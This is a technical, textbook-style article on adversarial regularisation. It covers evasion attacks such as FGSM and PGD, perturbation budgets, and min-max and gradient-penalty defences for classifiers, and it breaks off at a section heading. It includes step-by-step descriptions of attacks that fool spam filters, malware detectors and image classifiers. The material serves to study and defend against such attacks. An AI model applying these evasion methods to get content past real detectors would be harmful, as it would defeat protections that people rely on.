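# Adversarial regularisation: training classifiers to withstand evasion attacks

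## Evasion attacks and the aim of robust training

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a machine-learning model that is already in use so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might add innocuous words to an advertisement until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might change a photograph's label from correct to wrong by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

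Adversarial regularisation is a family of defences that act during training. The designer specifies what an attacker can change and by how much. Training then minimises the usual error together with a term that grows when such changes can increase the error. The term may be an explicit formula or come from attacks that the designer simulates against the model during training. The aim is a model that stays correct under every change the attacker could make to an input.

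### Classifiers and their two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this with many adjustable weights, written together as θ. Its last step, the softmax, turns the labels' raw scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. It rises from about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 to about 3 when the probability is 0.05.

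Two gradients of this loss matter here. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, shows how the loss changes when each weight is changed slightly and the data stay fixed. Training moves the weights against this gradient to reduce the loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, holds the weights fixed and shows the effect of slightly changing each pixel, which an attacker uses to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, requires a similar amount of computation for each. For a linear score w·x + b, the derivative with respect to the weights is x, and the derivative with respect to the input is w.

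### What the attacker controls and knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with training, for instance by planting bad examples in the data, so that the model learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, the model is already fixed and the adversary can only alter its inputs. Adversarial regularisation is used against evasion attacks, on the assumption that the training data are sound.

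Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the training data, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between.

Keeping a classifier's weights secret is weak protection against evasion. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. They allowed the attacker only to add embedded objects, because adding one is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) almost always failed to detect the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as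 well when the attacker didn't know the weights and had to train a stand-in model on 100 files labelled by the real detector. This is a good reason to test defences against white-box attackers, who know the weights, even where real attackers are unlikely to have them.

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters while leaving it readable. Researchers soon began designing linear learners with an adversary in mind. Nonlinear classifiers, which many hoped would be safer, also proved vulnerable. A 2013 result had seemed to support that hope, when Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear support vector machine,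 but that strategy suited linear models. The gradient-based attack that Biggio and colleagues published the same year evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a deep network's classification. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out what such networks learn, and expected to see visible changes to the objects or the background. The changes were almost invisible. The network classified slightly altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named these altered images adversarial examples and found that many of them also fooled networks trained separately on other data.

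### Norms and budgets

To train against an attacker, the designer has to say how large a change is permitted. The usual way is to write the altered input as x + δ and to bound the size of the perturbation δ in some norm. Take an image of three pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose that the attacker turns (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Then δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), and its size depends on the norm:

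| Norm | How to compute it | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l1, ‖δ‖₁ | add up the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7 |
| l2, ‖δ‖₂ | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l∞, ‖δ‖∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. An l1 budget favours attacks that change a few pixels a lot. An l∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so attackers generally change nearly all of them.

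Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The version of ImageNet usually used here contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The most common budget for colour images is 8/255 in the l∞ norm. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to eight levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is hard to see in a single pixel, but the total across an image is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74 and an l1 size of about 96. A budget can therefore be interpreted only with its norm and scale. Some papers use the 0 to 255 scale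 and write the same budget as ε = 8.

These norms are used for convenience, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them measures human perception perfectly. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. If every pixel may change by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to classify correctly. Actual attackers may not use norms at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, with no sign of optimisation.

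### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Within a small enough neighbourhood a smooth loss is close to linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by roughly δ·∇ₓL. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the best choice under that approximation is to move every pixel the full distance, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

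1. Compute the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) at the original input, with its true label.
2. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero).
3. Return x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), clipping any pixel that has left the valid range.

They explain the attack's success by the way small changes to many inputs add up. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

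Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a full-sized step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and take a step of size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the budget. For l∞ this means clipping each entry of the total perturbation to lie between −ε and ε, and then clipping pixels to the valid range.
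4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the result.

PGD-10 is projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps. It is called descent because maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising its negative. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already used the same method, stepping along a gradient and projecting the sample back whenever it moved too far from the original.

Both attacks search for the direction that harms the classifier most, and random noise is much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to 0%.

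### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try them all, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, explains that running an attack gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Certified methods, which prove that no permitted perturbation can cause an error, give a lower bound that is often far too low. In practice, reported robust accuracy is accuracy under a named attack, now often AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

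A network's measured robustness depends considerably on the attack used to test it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist l∞ perturbations of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. For comparison, an MNIST network they trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% clean accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

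A claim of robustness must specify several things before anyone can check it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-examined a series of published defences, offers a template consisting of an accuracy, a norm, a value of ε, and a statement of what the attacker knows.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as they come. Robust training looks for weights that make the average small after an attacker has done the worst it can to each input:

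minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues made this formula central to the subject, though they trace this type of problem to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The formula is attractive because it covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. If the inner maximum is small enough at some input, no permitted perturbation can change the classifier's answer there.

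The inner maximum has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but it is hard to compute for a deep network. There the loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, and climbing from one starting point finds only one of them. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The network is linear for any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, so an exact search could go through these cases one by one, but n units can give 2ⁿ cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a solver that rules out many cases early, and reports its use on networks with 300 ReLU units each. In the worst case, a network of that size would require solving about 10⁹⁰ linear problems, and image-recognition networks are typically much larger.

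Better programming is unlikely to remove the obstacle altogether. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network inside a box, the shape of an l∞ budget, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This result concerns the worst networks one could construct, but adding a little random noise to the weights to avoid those cases is unlikely to help in general. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that a method that checked such noisy networks exactly and quickly would also yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists believe possible.

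Robust training approximates the worst-case perturbation. An attack such as PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, though perhaps not the highest, and the defender updates the weights using ∇θL at the perturbed input. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the perturbation is a true maximiser. ReLU networks meet neither condition in practice, so the evidence that the update still works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist where such attacks do not find them.

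### Penalising weights and penalising sensitivity

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss to discourage some kinds of solution. The most familiar form is weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay is meant to stop a model fitting chance patterns in the training set, and it contains no information about an attacker.

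Weight decay helps a little. In a linear classifier, each weight determines how much the score changes with its pixel, so smaller weights make the score less sensitive. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with λ at 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, while test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%. This is a poor trade-off, since the distortion an attacker needed roughly doubled while errors on ordinary digits nearly tripled.

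Evasion attacks exploit a classifier's sensitivity to small changes in its input, and training can penalise that sensitivity directly. The simplest method adds the size of the input gradient at each training example, scaled by λ, to the loss as the penalty λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖. Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of their place in the network or the data, whereas the gradient penalty applies only where a small change to a training input would raise the loss. A network can therefore keep large weights if their effects cancel or if the example is already safely classified. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs perturbed by a current attack, penalises the same sensitivity implicitly.

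Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with weight decay on MNIST, using an l1 version of weight decay, which penalises absolute values instead of squares. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. For weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but had no regularising benefit. They explained that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, especially in a network with several layers. They also tried training on inputs with added random noise of the same size as the attack. That network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for one with no defence and 17.9% for one trained on the attack itself.

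## From the attacker's capabilities to a penalty: linear classifiers

A norm budget is one way to describe what an attacker can do. Researchers working on spam filters tried others, including lists of how undesirable each change is to the attacker, limits on the number of changes, and game-theoretic models. A norm budget is simpler than these, and for a linear classifier it turns training against the attacker into training with a penalty on the weights.

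### Ways to describe an attacker

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the attacker as a spammer who incurs a cost for every feature altered in a message and earns a fixed gain if the message gets through. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would fool the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. The costs therefore limit the attack indirectly. In the main experiments the gain was 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

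The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores. If all words are equally hard to add, the spammer's best plan is to add the most innocent-looking words first. For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter uses this plan to find the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It then adds up their probabilities to get the probability that a spam message would arrive in that form.

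The test data came from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer added words. With words added, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, it missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

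These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting to each other, but the contest never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two values. Words that the spammer used as camouflage soon became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they then stopped indicating spam.

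Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They also wrote the attacker's cost as Σ aᵢ|δᵢ|, where δᵢ is the change in feature i and aᵢ is the cost per unit of change. Limiting the total cost therefore limits the weighted l1 norm of the attacker's changes.

Another option is to limit how many features the attacker can remove. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, assumed that up to K features of each example might be set to zero at test time, as when a camera's pixels die or spammers stop using a telltale word. In a linear classifier with labels y = +1 or −1, feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the evidence for the correct label, so the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis minimised the loss after this deletion, together with a penalty on the squared weights, and showed that this is a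 quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. But with n examples and d features, the programme has roughly n × d variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine.

They tried the method on pairs of easily confused MNIST digits, with 50 training images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. As more pixels were deleted, the method's error rate rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine. Because the deletions were random, the best K was much smaller than the number of missing pixels. It was about 25 for telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing. They chose K using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images, which requires knowing in advance how many pixels will be missing.

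Both models leave open whether the attacker wants only to hurt the classifier, but the min-max objective assumes so, since it treats the learner's loss as the attacker's gain. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argue that this assumption is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking real mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. The paper therefore gives each side its own cost function and penalises the attacker for moving the data away from their original form.

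Because a game of this kind has no single worst case to train against, Brückner and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve by changing its own choice alone. They proved that at least one exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers are strongly convex, and the sets of possible actions are compact and convex. The equilibrium should also be unique, because if there are several and the two sides play different ones, both can do arbitrarily badly. Uniqueness is hard to prove, and the 2012 paper replaces a theorem from 2009 after Kanzow found a flaw in its proof.

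The Nash model also assumes that both sides act at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the learner commit first and the attacker respond, an order that suits white-box evasion.

A norm budget keeps this order of play but drops nearly everything else. The attacker can make any perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε without penalty, cannot make a larger one, and wants to maximise the classifier's loss. The designer doesn't have to guess anyone's profits or prices, but this model describes the attacker more crudely.

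### When attackers do not play the assumed game

Biggio and Roli object that adversarial learning isn't a board game with well-defined rules, and that real attackers may have quite different aims from those in the model. The history of spam supports them. The spammers in the 2004 experiments could add or swap words, but in 2005 real spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached image, where a text filter could not find it. Whatever difficulty the model assigned to each word change, it would not have covered this tactic. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with text-recognition software, and spammers then added noise to the images.

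Biggio and Roli suggest checking the assumed model of the attacker against observed attacks and revising it where the two differ. Defenders can collect new attacks with honeypots, which are services left vulnerable on purpose, and retrain often on them. These measures help only after an attack has happened, so Biggio and Roli also want designers to simulate likely attacks before deployment. Hard limits on the attacker, such as the add-only rule for PDF files, are useful in these simulations.

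They also object to the amount of computation game models require, since a learner may need a huge number of simulated attacks to cover a space with many features. Robust optimisation, the min-max approach, requires less computation, and for linear models it needs no simulated attacks.

### The exact penalty for a linear score

Take a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, which predicts +1 if w·x + b is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an example with true label y, define the margin as

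m = y(w·x + b).

The margin m is positive when the classifier is right, and grows with its confidence. Common losses depend only on m and fall as it rises. The logistic loss, for instance, is log(1 + e^(−m)), the cross-entropy for two classes.

Now let the attacker add δ to the input:

1. The new margin is y(w·(x + δ) + b) = m + y(w·δ). The perturbation affects only the last term.
2. The attacker wants that term to be as negative as possible. Whenever δ is within the budget, so is −δ, so the lowest value of y(w·δ) is minus the highest value of w·δ.
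3. Write δ = εu, with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The highest value of w·δ is then ε times the highest value of w·u over all u of size at most 1. This last quantity is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖⋆.
4. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is therefore m − ε‖w‖⋆.

Because the loss falls as the margin rises, the worst loss is simply the loss at this lowest margin:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = loss(m − ε‖w‖⋆).

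The formula no longer contains the inner maximisation, and it is exact if x can move freely in every direction. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker may do less damage than the formula predicts. In a deep network, the same expression holds only approximately, with the input gradient in place of w.

What remains is to find the dual norm for each kind of budget:

- **l∞ budget.** As in FGSM, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction. Feature j lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of the l∞ norm is therefore the l1 norm.
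- **l2 budget.** The most damaging direction is the one in which the score changes fastest, which is along w itself. The l2 norm is its own dual.
- **l1 budget.** The features share one allowance. A unit spent on feature j lowers the margin by |wⱼ|, so the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The dual norm is the l∞ norm.

An l∞ attacker thus gives rise to an l1 penalty because the l∞ budget lets every feature do its worst at once.

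### A worked example

Let w = (3, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5, 1) and y = +1. The margin is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the logistic loss is 0.049. With ε = 0.5, the three budgets have these effects:

| Budget | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | New margin | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 | 0.387 |
| l2 | √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 3.20 | (−0.47, 0.16, −0.08) | 3 − 1.60 = 1.40 | 0.221 |
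| l1 | 3 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 3 − 1.5 = 1.50 | 0.201 |

The classifier stays correct in all three cases. The attacker could bring the score to zero with a budget equal to the margin divided by the dual norm, which is 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67 in the l∞ norm, 0.94 in the l2 norm and 1 in the l1 norm. A designer can therefore compute a linear classifier's robust accuracy exactly by counting the examples whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖⋆.

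The same example works with other models of the attacker. Under the deletion model with K = 1, the attacker removes the first feature, which contributes 3, and the margin drops to zero. In Lowd and Meek's model, which multiplies the change to each feature by aᵢ, the dual norm becomes the largest value of |wᵢ|/aᵢ, so a weight matters more when its feature is easier to change. Suppose aᵢ is 6 for the first feature and 1 for the other two, and the multiplied changes can total at most 0.5. The three ratios are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the attacker changes the second feature, although its weight is only a third of the first feature's, and the margin falls to 2.5.

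The choice of norm can change which classifier is better. On the input (1, 1, 1), the weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give a margin of 3. Both have an l1 norm of 3, so an l∞ attacker reduces their margins equally. Their largest weights are 3 and 1, so an l1 attacker needs three times the budget to overturn the second classifier. Researchers had reached this idea by intuition before the theory existed. According to Biggio and Roli, defences proposed before 2010 made the weights of spam filters more uniform so that a spammer would have to change more words. Uniform weights have no special advantage against an l∞ attacker, and the l1 penalty tends to push weights to exactly zero.

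### A budget shared across the training set

The formula resembles ordinary regularisation, except that ordinary regularisation puts the penalty on the weights outside the loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the attacker for which the two match exactly.

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who perturbs the training examples under one budget c for the whole set, so that ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … ≤ c. Suppose also that the data are non-separable, meaning that no flat boundary classifies every training example correctly. Then the following two problems are equivalent:

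- minimise over w and b: the highest total hinge loss that this attacker can cause
- minimise over w and b: the total hinge loss on the original data, plus c‖w‖⋆

In the proof, the attacker uses the whole budget on one misclassified example. Non-separable data always include at least one, whatever w and b are. Such an example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so each unit the attacker takes off its margin adds one unit of loss, and the total rises by c‖w‖⋆. No other use of the budget raises the total more, because the hinge loss never rises by more than one unit per unit of margin lost.

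With the weights from the worked example and c = 0.5 in the l∞ norm, the attacker can lower the margin of a single example by 2.25. If the attacker perturbs a misclassified example, the loss rises by 2.25. If the attacker instead perturbs the example with margin 3, the margin falls to 0.75 and the loss rises only from 0 to 0.25, because the loss stays at 0 until the margin falls below 1.

This is also why the theorem requires non-separable data. When the classifier gets every training point right by a wide enough margin, the attacker wastes part of the budget, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. Some popular nonlinear support vector machines always separate their training data, so the exact result does not apply to them.

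Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they considered separate budgets far too conservative for noise, which is unlikely to disturb every example in the worst possible way at once. If each of n examples had its own budget of c, the total disturbance could reach nc, and the matching penalty could be n times as strong. The researchers were mainly interested in why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They treated the test set as a slightly disturbed copy of the training set, so the penalty limits how much worse the classifier can do on the test set.

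The shared budget is a poor fit for evasion attacks, because altering one message doesn't reduce how much a spammer can alter the next. The theorem explains why ordinary regularisation gives some protection, and which norm to penalise for a given kind of disturbance. But its attacker is weaker than the one in the min-max objective, who has a fresh budget ε for every input.

### A budget for each example

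When every example has its own budget, the exact formula applies to each one separately, and training minimises

the average over the training set of loss(m − ε‖w‖⋆).

The penalty is now inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the loss under attack for logistic regression, the linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. For this classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in the l∞ norm, and the loss under attack has the closed form log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). Their printed version is correct for y = +1 but has the wrong sign on the penalty for y = −1. When telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, their classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images attacked with ε = 0.25.

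They pointed out that this penalty can fade. The logistic loss is almost flat at large margins, so lowering a large margin hardly changes it. With the l∞ attack from the worked example, which lowers every margin by 2.25, the loss rises as follows:

| Original margin | Rise in logistic loss under attack | Rise from an added penalty of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 2.25 |

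The penalty inside the loss presses hardest on examples that are wrong or nearly wrong.

The penalty can fade altogether only if some boundary leaves every training example on the correct side and more than ε away, measured in the attacker's norm. Every worst-case margin is then positive, and multiplying w and b by a large number makes all these margins large, so the loss approaches zero and adversarial training sets no limit on the size of the weights. If the classes are too close together for such a boundary, the penalty never goes away. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it will make things worse for a model that already fits its training data poorly.

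With more than two classes, an ordinary l1 penalty overstates the threat further. It assumes the attacker can shift each class's score independently, but a single perturbation affects all the scores at once. The attacker can shrink the true class y's lead over a rival class k by ε‖w_y − w_k‖⋆, where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weight vectors, but the perturbation that does this may barely reduce y's lead over another class.

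*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) compares the two methods geometrically. Under an l2 budget, adversarial training in effect moves every training point a distance ε towards the boundary. Weight decay instead limits the length of w, which controls how sharply the loss changes with distance from the boundary. The paper favours weight decay because it remains stable at any strength, while adversarial training makes sense only for small perturbations. A large enough ε does carry points well into the other class, but ε, unlike a weight-decay coefficient, corresponds directly to an attacker's budget. The paper also finds that the two methods can complement each other when perturbations are small.

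### Linear regression under attack

Regression predicts a number instead of a class, and the usual loss is the squared error. An attacker can increase the error by pushing the prediction further from the target, in whichever direction it already misses. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst-case loss for an example with error r = y − w·x is

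(|r| + ε‖w‖⋆)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖⋆ + ε²‖w‖⋆².

They derive this and the classification formula from one theorem, which covers any convex loss of a linear score under a mild continuity condition. In the expanded form, the middle term is proportional to the error, so examples that the model fits badly add more to the penalty on the weights.

The result is close to two standard methods. Ridge regression penalises the squared l2 norm of the weights, and Lasso penalises their l1 norm, which sets many weights to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As they varied the penalty's strength, the weights from l∞ adversarial training almost matched Lasso's. Training against an l2 attacker behaved much like ridge regression.

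The methods differ when there are more weights than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training reaches such a solution exactly for every ε up to a threshold that can be computed from the data, while ridge regression and Lasso only approach one as their penalties shrink to zero.

A single training example shows why. Let the target be 1 and the input x have l2 length 1, and restrict the weights to multiples of the input, w = αx. Under an l2 budget of ε, the worst-case error is |1 − α| + ε|α|. Increasing α from 0 to 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by ε, so the best choice is α = 1, a perfect fit, if ε is below 1, and α = 0, which makes all the weights zero, if ε is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ instead gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ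 grows. On larger datasets, adversarial training also shrinks the weights gradually over an intermediate range of ε, but the switch to a perfect fit is still sudden.

The penalty is easier to set in adversarial training than in Lasso. Lasso's guarantee requires a penalty that grows with the noise in the data, which is usually unknown. For l∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee with ε proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of features and n the number of examples. This ε does not need to depend on the noise level because noisier data produce larger errors, which increase the middle term of the loss.

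*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) tested such a default by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. The model explained 35% of the variation, compared with 38% for Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Here ε is a statistical setting, not an attacker's budget. Even when there is an attacker, the best ε for training may differ from the attacker's, as it sometimes did in the 2023 experiments when models were tested under attack.

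Computation was an obstacle for problems of this size. FGSM solves the inner problem exactly, so the better attacks developed for deep networks bring no benefit. The outer minimisation is harder because the dual norm has kinks that slow gradient descent. After k steps, the guaranteed distance from the best loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. For classification, the 2024 paper replaces the norm with an extra variable constrained to be at least ε‖w‖⋆. This makes the objective smooth and improves the guarantee to 1/k, or to 1/k² with momentum. A related reformulation for regression solved the wheat problem in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day.

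The 2023 paper also considers training for the wrong norm. The perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm is the natural solution against an l2 attacker. If the attacker uses l∞ instead, the damage depends on the l1 norm of the weights, which can be up to √p times as large as the l2 norm, where p is the number of input values. The paper's bound on the extra error under attack grows at the same rate. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √p is about 55.

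## The gradient penalty of Lyu, Huang and Liang

A linear classifier's score changes at the same rate for every input, so its worst-case loss has an exact formula. In a deep network, the rate varies with the input. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss around each training input with a linear approximation and solved the attacker's problem exactly for that approximation. This gives a penalty on the input gradient, and the attacker's budget determines which norm of the gradient to penalise.

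### Deriving the penalty

The derivation starts from the min-max objective with a budget of ε in any lp norm. This norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the l1 and l2 norms, and the l∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) is denoted g.

1. Replace the loss near x with its first-order Taylor expansion, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.
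2. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g·δ. The best δ uses the whole budget, because lengthening a perturbation that raises a linear function raises it further.
3. At the maximum, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires |gᵢ| to be proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1) for every pixel i, with δᵢ and gᵢ sharing a sign.
4. Solving for δ and scaling it to size ε gives

   δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖⋆)^(1/(p−1)),

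   where ‖g‖⋆ is the dual norm, which for lp is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.
5. With this δ, the product g·δ equals ε‖g‖⋆. Training therefore minimises the average of

   L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖⋆.

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how the attack spreads over the image. Suppose one pixel's gradient is a third as large as another's. In the worst perturbation it moves a ninth as far if p = 1.5, a third as far if p = 2, and 0.58 times as far if p = 3. The three standard budgets give these results:

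| Budget | Worst δ under the approximation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, as in FGSM | ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ |
| l2 | ε∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂, a step of length ε along the gradient | ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ |
| l1 | the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε and the rest stay put | ε‖∇ₓL‖∞ |

Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They considered the penalty for an l∞ attacker, the l1 norm of the gradient, unnatural because it doesn't treat all directions alike. A gradient of l2 length 1 has an l1 norm of 1 if it points along a single pixel, but 28 if it spreads evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. They also disliked the l1 attacker's penalty because it acts on only one direction at a time. Both objections concern how the penalty behaves as a regulariser and ignore which attack the classifier will face. If the attacker has an l∞ budget, the damage depends on the l1 norm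 of the gradient.

Lyu, Huang and Liang used an approximation because they thought the exact problem was hard even for linear regression. The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues shows that it isn't hard with a single output. But Lyu's version has a matrix of weights and several outputs. In that case the attacker has to maximise a convex function, which can have many separate peaks.

### How far off the estimate can be

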